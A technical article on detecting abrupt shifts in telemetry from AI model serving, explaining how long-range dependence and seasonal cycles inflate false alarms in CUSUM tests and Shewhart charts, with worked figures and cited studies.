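# Change-point detection in AI service telemetry with long-range dependence and seasonal trends

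## What a telemetry monitor must decide, and the assumptions it makes

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with whether and when a series of measurements has shifted abruptly. It grew out of factory quality control, where Walter Shewhart set out his control charts in 1931 and E. S. Page the cumulative-sum test in 1954. Engineers now apply both methods to running software. A company that serves an AI model collects telemetry, meaning measurements that a system records about itself at regular intervals, such as the number of requests, the response time or the share of requests that fail. A monitor is a program that tests each series and raises an alarm when the series appears to have shifted. If no shift has occurred, the alarm is a false alarm, but someone still has to investigate it.

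To keep false alarms rare, most change-point tests assume that the correlation between random fluctuations fades quickly as the time between them grows. Traffic to online services often has daily and weekly cycles, and correlations that fade very slowly. How much this affects a test depends on where the test uses the assumption.

### What can happen in one series

The number of requests that reach an AI service in each five-minute interval forms a series with 288 points a day and 2,016 a week. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released the log of a commercial platform that hosts thousands of language models. The log contains 6.12 billion requests from between April 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 58,000 per interval. Such a series can show four kinds of movement, and an operator wants an alarm for only two.

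The most visible is the daily and weekly cycle. Traffic on that platform is highest in the afternoon and evening (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found afternoon peaks and early-morning lows at Alibaba's model service, measured in five-minute windows. The pattern never repeats exactly. Alibaba's largest general-purpose model received requests in bursts throughout one Monday and Tuesday, but much more evenly by Thursday and Friday. *Prism* (2025) compared each model's request rate on consecutive days in four production traces and described the traffic as highly unpredictable. A daily or weekly load pattern whose shape and size vary like this is usually called a quasi-seasonal trend.

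The level can also drift beneath the cycle. In Nixon and colleagues' log, daily volume rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and declined into early 2026. Such a drift is too gradual to see from one interval to the next, even though it becomes large over months.

A change-point is a time at which the distribution of the series, here mostly its mean, shifts abruptly. Suppose the count falls from around 70,000 to around 60,000 within one interval on a Tuesday afternoon and is just as low on the following afternoons. A large customer may have left, or a routing error may be sending part of the traffic elsewhere. If the count instead returns to its usual pattern after two hours because an engineer has repaired the fault, the shift was a transient change.

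Artemov and Burnaev (2016), in *Detecting Performance Degradation of Software-Intensive Systems*, who worked with request counts from the Russian internet company Yandex, put all of this into one model:

X_t = f(t) + μ·1[θ ≤ t ≤ θ + Δt] + σZ_t

Here f(t) is the drift and the cycle together, μ is the size of the shift, θ is the time it begins and Δt is its duration. The bracket equals 1 during the shift and 0 otherwise. Z_t is noise with unit variance, scaled by σ. In their simulations the shift lasted between 5 and 100 points, or 25 minutes to a little over eight hours. For a lasting change, Δt runs to the end of the record.

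### Load telemetry and quality telemetry

Load telemetry describes how much work arrives and how the machines handle it. It includes request counts, queue lengths and counts of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Latency is mostly load telemetry too. Nixon and colleagues found that the total time for a request grows with the length of the answer, and the wait for the first token grows with the length of the prompt. A jump in latency may therefore mean only that users have started pasting in longer documents.

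Quality telemetry tracks a model's answers through regular evaluation scores, user complaints and refusal rates. The model could start giving worse answers at the same speed to the same number of users without changing any load series.

Load telemetry is also far more plentiful, because the serving software produces it with every request, while a quality score needs a person or program to judge the answer. An evaluation that runs once a day yields seven points a week, while a load series recorded every five minutes yields 2,016. The log of Nixon and colleagues contains identifiers, timestamps, token counts, the number of tokens reused from a cache and the time to the first token, but no field that scores an answer. Load measurements can mislead when used as a substitute for quality scores. In that log the median answer shrank over the year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred,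 but the mix of models and users changed over the same months, so the drop may not mean that a model was failing. Findings about noise in load series don't automatically apply to evaluation scores either, because the two kinds of series have different origins. Somebody has to measure the correlations in each.

### Looking back and watching live

In offline testing, an engineer who asks on Monday whether last week's traffic shifted can examine all 2,016 points together. An online monitor receives one point at a time and must either raise an alarm or wait for the next. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the online problem, describes the aim as detecting a change as quickly as possible subject to a limit on false alarms.

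The Shewhart chart is the simplest online rule. It compares the latest point with fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the normal mean, and ignores all earlier points. It detects big jumps well, but it may miss a small lasting shift that raises many points slightly without pushing any of them past the limits.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up those small excesses. Starting from T_0 = 0, it updates with each observation:

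T_t = max(0, T_{t−1} + z_t)

The alarm goes off when T_t reaches a threshold h. The increment z_t is the logarithm of the ratio of the new observation's probability density under the shifted distribution to its density under the pre-change distribution. Before a change, z_t is negative on average, and the maximum keeps the sum from falling below zero, so the sum stays near zero. After the change, z_t is positive on average and the sum climbs. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to δ, the increment is z_t = δ(x_t − δ/2). With δ = 1, each observation adds x_t − 1/2 to the sum. A second sum, with the sign of x_t reversed, detects downward shifts.

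*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through fifteen simulated measurements whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. All fifteen stay within the Shewhart limits. A CUSUM with δ = 1 and a threshold of h = 5 rises from 0.14 at the seventh measurement to 4.98 at the eleventh and 5.91 at the twelfth, so it raises the alarm on the fifth measurement after the shift. If telemetry is recorded every five minutes, that would be a delay of 25 minutes.

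The offline version looks for the place where the record splits most sharply. Write S_k for the sum of the first k observations out of n. If the mean never changed, S_k should be close to its proportional share of the total, (k/n)S_n. Berkes, Horváth and colleagues (2006), in *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean*, give the statistic as the largest gap between the two, on a standard scale:

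C_n = max over k of |S_k − (k/n)S_n| / (s√n)

The k with the largest gap is the estimated time of the change, and s measures the size of the noise. For independent observations, s is the ordinary standard deviation, and a test with a 5 percent false-alarm probability rejects "no change" when C_n exceeds about 1.36. Offline tests are sensitive to small shifts because they can average over days. Over a week of 2,016 points, a lasting shift of a fifth of a standard deviation that starts midweek contributes about 2.2 to C_n.

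None of these procedures works on raw request counts. In Artemov and Burnaev's simulations, the daily cycle is a sine wave with an amplitude of 1.5 noise standard deviations. If the CUSUM just described were run on such a series with the daily mean as its baseline, it would cross its threshold every day, about three hours after the load rises through that mean, even when nothing is wrong. Operators therefore estimate the trend and seasonal pattern, subtract them, and test the remaining residuals. But the residuals fit the textbook assumptions badly. Artemov and Burnaev point out that the fitted trend only approximates the real one and carries estimation error, that nobody knows in advance what a fault will look like, and that any model of the noise is partly wrong.

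### Measuring false alarms and delay

The false-alarm probability is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. It covers the whole sample for an offline test, and a single check or some stated period for an online rule. Statisticians more often describe an online rule by its average run length, the mean number of checks before a false alarm. If the monitor restarts after each false alarm, this is also the mean time between them, and its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, use a common version. They average the delay over cases where no alarm came before the change, and assume the change occurs at the time that makes this average largest.

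*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the mean number of checks until an alarm for independent Gaussian data. The times in the table are based on one check every five minutes.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart, limits at 3 | CUSUM, δ = 1 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 checks (31 hours) | 465 checks (39 hours) |
| 0.5 | 155 checks (13 hours) | 38 checks (3 hours 10 minutes) |
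| 1 | 44 checks (3 hours 40 minutes) | 10 checks (52 minutes) |
| 2 | 6.3 checks (32 minutes) | 4.0 checks (20 minutes) |
| 3 | 2.0 checks (10 minutes) | 2.6 checks (13 minutes) |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and still detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast. The Shewhart chart is faster only on large jumps.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the shift sooner, but it had already raised a false alarm at observation 112.

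For independent data, an operator can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay. To hold the false-alarm rate to a small α, the operator can set the threshold at |log α|, which gives a delay of roughly |log α|/D. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the shifted distribution is from the original one. For a shift of δ standard deviations in Gaussian noise, D equals δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 checks, or 23 minutes, to the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift.

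### An alarm budget

Operators usually watch many series. Suppose a monitor checks each of 1,000 series 288 times a day, with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 per check. It would make 288,000 checks a day and raise 288 false alarms on average, or one every five minutes.

A service can easily have 1,000 series to monitor. In the log of Nixon and colleagues, more than 400 models were active per day at the peak, so three measurements per model would produce over 1,000 series. Artemov and Burnaev put the number of measured characteristics at Yandex in the hundreds of thousands, and 100,000 series would produce 28,800 false alarms a day. The customary Shewhart limits are looser, with a false-alarm probability of 0.0027 per check, which means about 780 false alarms a day across 1,000 series.

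The average of 288 false alarms a day holds whether or not the checks are independent, because expected values add in both cases. Independence does affect how the alarms are spread across series and over time. If all the checks are independent, about three-quarters of the series have no false alarm on a given day, and the daily total has a standard deviation of only 17. If the noise is correlated, the alarms cluster. One series may stay above its limit for hours, and series that share users may cross their limits together.

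An on-call team that can tolerate two false alarms a day needs a false-alarm probability of about 7 in a million per check, or one false alarm per series every 500 days. By the formula above, lowering the probability from 0.001 to this level means a CUSUM takes about ten more checks, or some 50 minutes, to detect a shift of one standard deviation. That delay seems worthwhile to me for 286 fewer alarms a day, provided that the threshold achieves the intended false-alarm rate.

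### Short and long memory

Whether it does depends on the autocorrelation of the noise. The autocorrelation ρ(k) is the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by a lag of k steps. The autocovariance γ(k) is the same quantity before division by the variance. Independent noise has ρ(k) = 0 at every nonzero lag.

Noise has short memory if its autocorrelations decay fast enough to have a finite sum. The standard example is the first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is a fraction λ of the previous one plus a new random term, so the autocorrelation at lag k is ρ(k) = λ^k. *Differential Entropy Rate Characterisations of Long Range Dependent Processes* (2021) notes that an analyst can often ignore correlations beyond some short lag when they decay this fast. Noise has long-range dependence, or long memory, if its autocorrelations decay so slowly that their sum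 diverges. *Long-Range Dependence* (Karagiannis, Molle and Faloutsos, 2004), a review of ten years of internet traffic modelling, uses this definition.

The Hurst exponent H, a number between 0 and 1, measures this persistence. In the usual long-memory models, H is between 0.5 and 1 and the autocovariance at lag k decays like k^(2H−2). A value of 0.5 corresponds to short memory, and below 0.5 the noise tends to reverse itself. Some authors instead use the memory parameter d = H − 1/2.

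The standard model of such noise is fractional Gaussian noise. It consists of the steps of fractional Brownian motion, a random walk whose steps are correlated with one another. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) gives its exact autocorrelation:

ρ(k) = ½(|k+1|^(2H) − 2|k|^(2H) + |k−1|^(2H))

For large k this approaches H(2H−1)k^(2H−2). When H = 0.5, it is zero at every lag of one or more, so the noise is independent. The sum over all lags converges when H is below 0.5 and diverges when H is above 0.5, as explained in *whittlehurst* (2025), which describes a software package for estimating H.

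At H = 0.9, the correlation between five-minute points is 0.74 for neighbours, 0.44 an hour apart, 0.23 a day apart and 0.16 a week apart. In an autoregressive series with the same correlation between neighbours, the correlation falls to 0.03 after an hour and is effectively zero after a day. The two series can look rather similar over the first few lags. Both have a constant mean, so neither contains a change-point.

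### Where the assumption enters each threshold

In a Shewhart chart the limits depend only on the mean and standard deviation of single points. If the operator knows both exactly, correlation changes how false alarms cluster but not their average number. In practice the operator estimates them from past data, and long memory in the noise makes the estimated mean much less accurate. The average of a week of points has a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations if the points are independent, but 0.47 if they are fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.9. A baseline that is wrong by half a standard deviation has the same effect as a lasting shift of that size. Even if the noise is otherwise independent, the table above shows that such a shift triggers a Shewhart alarm after 155 checks on average instead of 370, and a CUSUM alarm after 38 instead of 465.

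Another weakness of the online CUSUM is that it adds up the increments as if each were independent evidence. When noise is positively correlated, high values tend to occur together, so the sum counts the same chance fluctuation several times. Polunchenko and Raghavan cite case studies in which charts designed for independent data led to seriously misleading conclusions on autoregressive data.

If the memory is short and the operator knows its form, subtracting λ times the previous observation from each new one leaves independent values. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that a change in the mean alone then reduces exactly to the textbook problem. But with λ = 0.74, a shift of one standard deviation in the original series becomes only 0.39 standard deviations after the subtraction, and by the delay formula detection takes nearly seven times as long at the same false-alarm rate. Xie and colleagues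 describe the general form of this method, in which z_t compares the probabilities of the new observation given all earlier ones. It requires a correct model of the whole dependence, and the average of the increments after a change must converge to a constant.

The offline test depends heavily on s. The long-run variance determines how much a sum of dependent observations varies, and it equals the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the autocovariances at all positive lags. For the autoregressive series with λ = 0.74, it is 6.7 times the ordinary variance. Using the ordinary standard deviation for s therefore makes C_n about 2.6 times too large, and a test with a nominal false-alarm probability of 5 percent then rejects in about 95 percent of long records that contain no change.

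Berkes and colleagues therefore estimate s² by adding the sample autocovariances up to some maximum lag, with weights that decline linearly. The maximum lag must grow with the length of the record, but more slowly. If the autocovariances have a finite sum and some further regularity conditions hold, C_n behaves for large n like the greatest height of a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero. The threshold of 1.36 comes from the distribution of that height. Online tests that learn their baseline from an initial stretch of data can depend on the same condition. *Open-end nonparametric sequential change-point detection based on the retrospective CUSUM statistic* (2020), for example, requires a positive, finite long-run variance and estimates it from the learning sample. Under long-range dependence the sum of the autocovariances is infinite, so there is no finite variance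 to estimate, and Berkes and colleagues prove that C_n then grows without limit even though the mean never changes.

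## What the theorems prove about alarms under long memory

Long memory makes averages unreliable, and both CUSUM tests and control charts depend on averages. In an offline CUSUM, the resulting error grows with the length of the record. In an online CUSUM, long memory changes how the threshold controls false alarms. Control chart limits are rarely correct, but when they are, long memory doesn't change the average number of false alarms.

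### How much a week of data is worth

The sum of n points of fractional Gaussian noise has variance σ²n^(2H), where σ is the standard deviation of a single point. Dividing the sum by n gives the mean, whose standard deviation is therefore:

σn^(H−1)

When H = 0.5 this is the usual σ/√n. As H approaches 1 the exponent approaches zero, and averaging more points hardly helps. The effective sample size, shown in brackets in the table, is the number of independent observations whose mean would be equally accurate. It equals n^(2−2H).

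| Five-minute points averaged | H = 0.5 | H = 0.8 | H = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (288) | 0.059σ (288) | 0.32σ (10) | 0.75σ (1.8) |
| One week (2,016) | 0.022σ (2,016) | 0.22σ (21) | 0.68σ (2.1) |
| One year (105,120) | 0.003σ (105,120) | 0.10σ (102) | 0.56σ (3.2) |

At H = 0.95, a week of telemetry estimates the mean about as accurately as two independent readings, and a year of telemetry about as accurately as three. To halve the error, an operator needs 4 times as much data at H = 0.5, 32 times at H = 0.8 and about a million times at H = 0.95.

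Network engineers faced this problem in the 1990s. Norros (1995), in *On the Use of Fractional Brownian Motion*, modelled data traffic as a constant rate plus fractional Brownian motion. He described an H of about 0.85 as fairly typical of daytime Ethernet traffic, and noted that estimating the mean rate reliably takes hours when H is high.

### Why the offline CUSUM diverges

The offline CUSUM compares parts of one record with each other. Some of this error therefore cancels, because very slow fluctuations raise or lower the whole week together. At H = 0.95, the difference between the means of the week's two halves has a standard deviation of 0.37σ, well below the 0.68σ in the table. But for independent noise it would be 0.045σ, so a gap of 0.37σ would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

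The long-run variance is supposed to correct for this. Berkes and colleagues estimate it with s², a weighted sum of autocovariances called the Bartlett estimate, whose maximum lag q is called the bandwidth. Apart from sampling error, s² equals the variance of a sum of q + 1 consecutive points, divided by q + 1. With q = 11, s² is the variance of an hour's total, divided by 12.

The test then extrapolates from the hour to the week as if the variance of a sum grew in proportion to its length. This is nearly right for short memory, but for fractional Gaussian noise the standard deviation of a sum of n terms grows like n^H instead of √n. A week contains 168 hours, so the extrapolated standard deviation is too small by a factor of 168^(H−1/2), which is 4.7 at H = 0.8 and 10 at H = 0.95.

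Theorem 3.3 of Berkes and colleagues gives the general result. If the mean never changes and the noise has long memory, then as n grows:

(q/n)^(H−1/2) C_n → max over t of |W_H(t) − tW_H(1)|

Here W_H is fractional Brownian motion and t runs from 0 to 1. The expression inside the bars is a fractional Brownian bridge, the long-memory version of the Brownian bridge. The right-hand side has a fixed distribution, so C_n must grow like (n/q)^(H−1/2). The theorem covers every bandwidth q that grows without limit but more slowly than n, so no such bandwidth keeps C_n from growing. The theorem assumes some regularity conditions, which the widely used fractional ARIMA models satisfy.

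The growth rate alone does not show how often a test on one week gives a false alarm, because the bridge becomes flatter as H rises. At its midpoint the bridge has standard deviation √(0.5^(2H) − 0.25). Multiplying this by the growth factor gives the typical size of C_n halfway through a week in which nothing has changed:

| H | Bridge at midpoint | C_n at midpoint, ordinary standard deviation for s | C_n at midpoint, Bartlett estimate over one hour |
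|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Without the correction, the gap at the midpoint alone exceeds the critical value of 1.36 in about 62 percent of weeks at H = 0.8 and 74 percent at H = 0.95. With the correction, it exceeds that value in about 30 percent of weeks at either value of H. The actual false-alarm rates must be higher, because the test uses the largest gap anywhere in the week, not just the one at the midpoint.

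Collecting more data makes this worse. Suppose an operator whose telemetry has H = 0.8 extends the record from a week to a year and lengthens the bandwidth in proportion to the cube root of n, from one hour to about four. The typical size of C_n at the midpoint rises from 1.3 to 2.9, and C_n then exceeds the critical value at the midpoint alone 63 percent of the time.

A much wider bandwidth helps on a record of fixed length. With blocks of a day instead of an hour, the midpoint value for a week at H = 0.8 falls to 0.51, almost the same as for independent noise. But the estimate of s then uses only seven separate days, and the larger s hides real changes. A midweek shift of a fifth of a standard deviation would contribute only 0.4 to C_n, compared with 2.2 for independent noise.

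Berkes and colleagues prove in a companion theorem that a real shift in short-memory data also makes C_n grow without limit. A large C_n can therefore come from either long memory or a shift, so they built a further test to distinguish the two.

### What a correctly scaled test can detect

An operator who knows H can correct the test by dividing the largest gap by a multiple of n^H instead of √n. Dehling, Rooch and Taqqu (2012) show in *Nonparametric Change-Point Tests for Long-Range Dependent Data* that the CUSUM statistic then converges in distribution to the maximum of a fractional Brownian bridge. They simulated 10,000 paths of fractional Brownian motion to find critical values.

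The false-alarm rate is now controlled, but only if the operator uses the correct H. If the operator uses 0.8 when the true value is 0.85, the threshold for a week of data is about 20 percent too low, an estimate based on the midpoint of the bridge.

The correct scaling also makes small shifts undetectable. In *Power of change-point tests for long-range dependent data*, Dehling, Rooch and Taqqu (2017) calculated the probability that the test detects a shift of a given size. As the record grows, the smallest detectable shift shrinks like 1/√n under short memory, but only like n^(H−1) for long-memory Gaussian noise. Suppose a midweek shift stands out only if it moves the test statistic at the midpoint by twice the standard deviation that the statistic has there under noise alone. The shift must then be at least 0.09σ for independent noise, 0.49σ at H = 0.8 and 0.73σ at H = 0.95.

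Telemetry such as latency often contains extreme values, and one request that hangs for minutes can distort a test statistic based on sums. A Wilcoxon rank test avoids this by counting, for each possible split of the record, how often a later observation exceeds an earlier one. A huge value therefore counts no more than one that barely exceeds the rest. Taking logarithms, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation, leaves the test result unchanged.

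For independent Gaussian data, the efficiency of the rank test relative to the CUSUM is 3/π, so the rank test needs about 5 percent more observations to detect the same shift equally often. Dehling and colleagues were surprised to find that under long memory this ratio is exactly 1.

This is because slow fluctuations dominate both statistics in large samples. Converting Gaussian data to ranks shrinks the effects of those fluctuations and of a small shift by the same factor, 1/(2√π), so their ratio doesn't change. In a long Gaussian record, using ranks therefore loses no power to detect a small shift. It also protects against outliers, but it doesn't correct for the long memory.

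The CUSUM estimate of when a change occurred always returns a date, even if nothing changed. Horváth and Kokoszka (1997), in *The effect of long-range dependence on change-point estimators*, derived the distribution of this estimate for long-memory Gaussian noise when the shift shrinks as the record grows. Betken (2016), in *Change point estimation based on Wilcoxon tests*, obtained a very similar distribution for the rank-based estimate.

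In Betken's results, the typical error in dating a small shift of size δ is proportional to δ^(−1/(1−H)). Halving the shift multiplies the error by 4 at H = 0.5 and by 32 at H = 0.8. If the shift has a fixed size, the error stays bounded as the record grows, for any H below 1. Betken repeats Ben Hariz and Wylie's explanation that long memory makes the statistic converge more slowly but also makes its random part smoother, and that the two effects offset each other. An operator can therefore still date a large shift reasonably well if one has occurred, but deciding whether one has occurred is harder.

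### The online CUSUM as a queue

An online CUSUM has no fixed record over which its error could grow. Its weakness is easiest to understand by comparing it to a queue. Suppose a server can process v more units of work per step than arrive on average. If x_t is the amount by which arrivals differ from their average, the backlog follows the recursion:

Q_t = max(0, Q_{t−1} + x_t − v)

This is the CUSUM update, with v = 1/2 for the version that adds x_t − 1/2 to the sum. Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues (2018) explain the connection using a random walk in *Changepoint Detection for Dependent Gaussian Sequences*. The CUSUM and the backlog both equal the walk's height above its lowest point so far. A false alarm occurs when the backlog passes the threshold h even though the average arrival rate has not changed. After a real shift of size δ, work arrives faster than the server can process it, and the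 backlog grows by δ − v per step.

Queueing theorists had strong reasons to study long-memory arrivals, because a router loses data when its buffer overflows. In *A storage model with self-similar input*, Norros (1994) proved a lower bound on the probability that the backlog exceeds a given level h. For the backlog to reach h over t steps, the noise in those steps must add up to at least h + vt, and the summed noise has standard deviation σt^H. This is most likely when t = Hh/((1−H)v), and the bound is the Gaussian probability for that one stretch.

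Replacing the Gaussian tail probability by a simple exponential gives the approximation that Norros recommends:

P(Q > h) ≈ exp(−v^(2H) h^(2−2H) / (2κ²σ²)), with κ = H^H (1−H)^(1−H)

At H = 0.5 this becomes exp(−2vh/σ²), which is exact if time is continuous. At larger H, the exponent on the threshold h is 2 − 2H, which is 0.4 at H = 0.8 and 0.1 at H = 0.95, so raising the threshold has less effect as H grows.

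Zeevi and Glynn (2000), in *On the Maximum Workload of a Queue Fed by Fractional Brownian Motion*, proved the corresponding result for the time to a false alarm, which is the time until the backlog first reaches h. The logarithm of this time grows like h^(2−2H). Jana and Dey (2000), in *Change Detection in Teletraffic Models*, state the usual rule for CUSUM tests, which is that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only linearly. This property makes the CUSUM attractive, but it depends on short memory.

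### What it costs to restore the threshold

The figures below use v = 0.5, σ = 1 and h = 5, the textbook settings for detecting a shift of one standard deviation. They are new, approximate calculations from the formulas of Norros and of Zeevi and Glynn, not results from their papers. The probability in the first row is the share of time that the sum, if never reset, would spend above the threshold.

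| | H = 0.5 | H = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exceeding h = 5 with no change | 0.7% | about 43% |
| Threshold that gives 0.7% | 5 | about 414 |
| Mean delay for a one-σ shift at that threshold | 10 steps (50 minutes) | about 830 steps (2.9 days) |
| Standard deviation of the delay | 6 steps | about 430 steps |
| Extra delay to make exceedances ten times rarer | 4.6 steps | about 1,300 steps (4.5 days) |

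At H = 0.8 the monitor with the textbook threshold would be in alarm almost half the time. Raising the threshold to 414 fixes this, but the monitor then takes about three days to detect a one-σ shift, and many transient changes would be over by then. At H = 0.95 the same calculation gives a threshold of about 10^14, which is too high for any shift to trigger an alarm in a useful time.

The exponential approximation probably overstates the problem at low thresholds. For h = 5 and H = 0.8, Norros's lower bound is 9.6 percent. *Link Dimensioning for Fractional Brownian Input*, by Chen, Addie and Zukerman, proposes another formula and compares it with simulations at the same v and σ, for H from 0.3 to 0.7. The formula's results usually fell within the simulations' error bars. Extended to H = 0.8, the formula gives about 25 percent instead of 43, and a threshold of about 243 instead of 414. The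 delay would then be about 490 steps, or 40 hours.

When Norros fed simulated fractional Brownian traffic into a simulated link, his approximation also gave higher probabilities than the queue produced, even though he had derived it from a lower bound. All these formulas treat time as continuous, so they count brief peaks that a monitor checking every five minutes would miss. But when Norros fed a recorded Ethernet trace into the same link, the queue was mostly longer than his approximation predicted, so real traffic may not be as mild as these corrections suggest.

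Even with these corrections, detection is much slower under long memory. Norros's lower bound alone implies that the threshold must be at least about 121 to bring the probability down to 0.7 percent at H = 0.8. Even a threshold of 121 means an average delay of about 240 steps, or 20 hours, compared with 50 minutes for independent noise.

Smaller shifts take even longer to detect. An operator who wants to detect a shift half as large would normally halve v. By Norros's scaling law, the threshold must then be twice as high at H = 0.5 and 16 times as high at H = 0.8 to keep the same false-alarm probability. The sum also climbs half as fast after the smaller shift, so the delay increases by a factor of 4 at H = 0.5 and 32 at H = 0.8. These ratios come from an exact property of fractional Brownian motion and don't depend on the approximate probabilities.

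Some of the delay comes from the textbook practice of setting v to half the expected shift, which is best for independent noise but not for noise with long memory. In Norros's formula, v = Hδ minimises the average delay at a fixed false-alarm probability. At H = 0.8, with v = 0.8 and a threshold of about 63, the average delay falls from 830 steps to about 320, a little over a day. However, the delay then varies widely, because the sum rises by only 0.2 per step on average after the shift. The formula of Zeevi and Glynn gives a standard deviation of about 500 steps, which is more than the average delay.

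### Control charts raise their false alarms in clusters

A Shewhart chart avoids the queue's problem because it does not sum observations over time. With three-sigma limits based on the true mean and standard deviation, it raises about 5.4 false alarms a week on a five-minute series, whatever the value of H.

Long memory makes false alarms cluster. With independent noise, the chance that a point above the upper limit is followed by another is 0.135 percent, the same as for any other point. In fractional Gaussian noise, it is about 7 percent at H = 0.8 and 38 percent at H = 0.95. At H = 0.95, the daily mean has a standard deviation of 0.75σ, so the alarms concentrate on a few unusual days. The chart raises roughly three false alarms on a day whose mean is 1.5σ above normal and practically none on a day whose mean is close to normal.

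Clustering can let the engineer on call deal with several alarms in one investigation, but a cluster also looks much more like a real fault than an isolated point does. A common precaution is to page someone only after two consecutive points exceed the limit. At H = 0.95, two consecutive points exceed the limit by chance about 280 times as often as they would if the points were independent, so the precaution gives far less protection than its designer expected.

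Ellens and colleagues criticise the average run length because it limits the average number of false alarms but not how much that number varies. Their example is a hospital that monitors many patients at once, where a burst of false alarms could overwhelm the staff. They propose limiting the probability of a false alarm in every window of data instead.

Very high limits reduce the clustering. Zeevi and Glynn's proof uses a theorem that the highest peaks of long-memory Gaussian noise behave increasingly like those of independent data as the record and the limit grow together. The 38 percent figure shows that a limit of three standard deviations is far too low for this when H is 0.95.

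### Short baselines make the limits too narrow

These calculations assume that the operator knows σ. In practice the operator estimates it from a baseline period, and long memory makes the estimate too small. The sample variance measures how far points lie from the mean of the baseline. It leaves out how far that mean lies from the long-run mean. On average it therefore falls short of σ² by the variance of the sample mean, which gives, apart from a negligible factor:

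E(s²) = σ²(1 − n^(2H−2))

The variance estimated from one day's 288 points falls short of the true variance, on average, by a third of one percent when the noise is independent and by 57 percent when H = 0.95. In the second case the estimated standard deviation is about 0.66σ, so limits set at three estimated standard deviations lie only 1.97 true standard deviations from the centre. Even if the chart has the right centre, about 4.9 percent of points fall outside these limits, which gives 14 false alarms a day instead of the 0.8 the operator expects.

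The estimate improves only slowly as the baseline grows. It rises to 0.73σ after a week and 0.83σ after a year, and even the year-long baseline leaves nearly four false alarms a day. The problem is much milder at H = 0.8, where a one-day baseline gives 0.95σ and about 1.3 false alarms a day.

The offline CUSUM has the same shortfall, because the Bartlett estimate also uses deviations from the sample mean. For a week at H = 0.95 with one-hour blocks, the expected value of s² falls from 9.4 to about 3.7. This makes s about a third too small, in addition to the error from extrapolating an hour to a week.

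The centre of the chart usually comes from the same baseline day. At H = 0.95, this partly compensates for the narrow limits at first, because the next day tends to share the baseline's slow fluctuations. If s takes its expected value, the chart raises about 3 false alarms on the next day, 7 a day after a week and 15 a day after a year. The rate rises because the noise drifts from its level on the baseline day, even though the mean has not changed.

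An online CUSUM with this baseline becomes unreliable sooner. On about two in five of the following days, the day's mean differs from the baseline by more than half an estimated standard deviation. That is more than v, so one of the two sums tends to climb all day. Recalculating the baseline every morning stops the errors from growing as the baseline ages and holds the Shewhart chart at about 3 false alarms a day. But a real shift that lasts overnight becomes part of the new baseline, and the chart can no longer detect it.

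## How often tests reject in simulations, and which redesigned tests hold up

Wenger (2020), in *memochange-Tutorial*, simulated 500 short-memory series and 500 long-memory series, each with 500 points and no change. The standard offline CUSUM test, run at the 5 percent level, rejected "no change" in 5.6 percent of the short-memory series and 99.2 percent of the long-memory series. The tutorial accompanies memochange, an R package of redesigned tests.

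The series come from the simplest fractional ARIMA model. Each point is a weighted sum of all random shocks so far, and the weight of a shock j steps back decays like j^(d−1). At d = 0 only the latest shock has any weight, so the points are independent. Wenger's long-memory series have d = 0.45 (H = 0.95), close to d = 0.5, where the variance becomes infinite. The correlation is 0.82 between neighbouring points and still 0.52 between points 100 steps apart.

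Long memory only partly explains the 99.2 percent rejection rate. The test divides by the ordinary standard deviation, so it would also reject in about 99 percent of long records from a short-memory autoregressive series with the same correlation of 0.82 between neighbouring observations.

A milder case separates the two effects better. In *Testing for Structural Changes in the Presence of Long Memory*, Krämer and Sibbertsen (2002) simulated series of 200 points with d = 0.2. At that value, neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.25 and points 100 steps apart have a correlation of 0.016, which few analysts would notice on a plot. The test still rejected about 50 percent of these series. It would reject about 22 percent of autoregressive series with the same correlation between neighbours, regardless of their length. In Krämer and Sibbertsen's simulations, the rejection rate rose with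 both series length and d, as the divergence theorem predicts.

Krämer and Sibbertsen also tried an older CUSUM that compares each point only with the mean of the points before it. They hoped that these deviations would not inherit the long memory. False rejections fell to about 20 percent in the same setting, but Krämer and Sibbertsen proved that this statistic diverges too.

### Correcting the variance for long memory

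The most direct fix is to divide the largest CUSUM gap by a multiple of n^H instead of √n. The analyst first estimates d, which gives H, and then estimates V, where V·n^(2H) is the variance of a sum of n points. The divisor and the critical value both depend on the estimated H.

Most of these tests use the local Whittle estimate of d, which is computed from the periodogram. The periodogram splits a record's variance by frequency. Long memory concentrates variance at low frequencies, and the estimate measures how steeply the variance rises as frequency falls, using only the m lowest frequencies. Its standard error is about 1/(2√m). Wenger sets m to about n^0.65, which gives a standard error of 0.07 for 500 points and 0.04 for a week of five-minute data.

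*Simulation Change in Mean*, another document from the memochange package, repeats the published experiments on each test with 500 series per setting. For d from 0 to 0.4, the memory-corrected CUSUM rejected 2.2 to 6.4 percent of series without a change. However, the code gives the test the true d, which no operator knows. Wenger reports that tests of this type often reject too many series in larger simulations.

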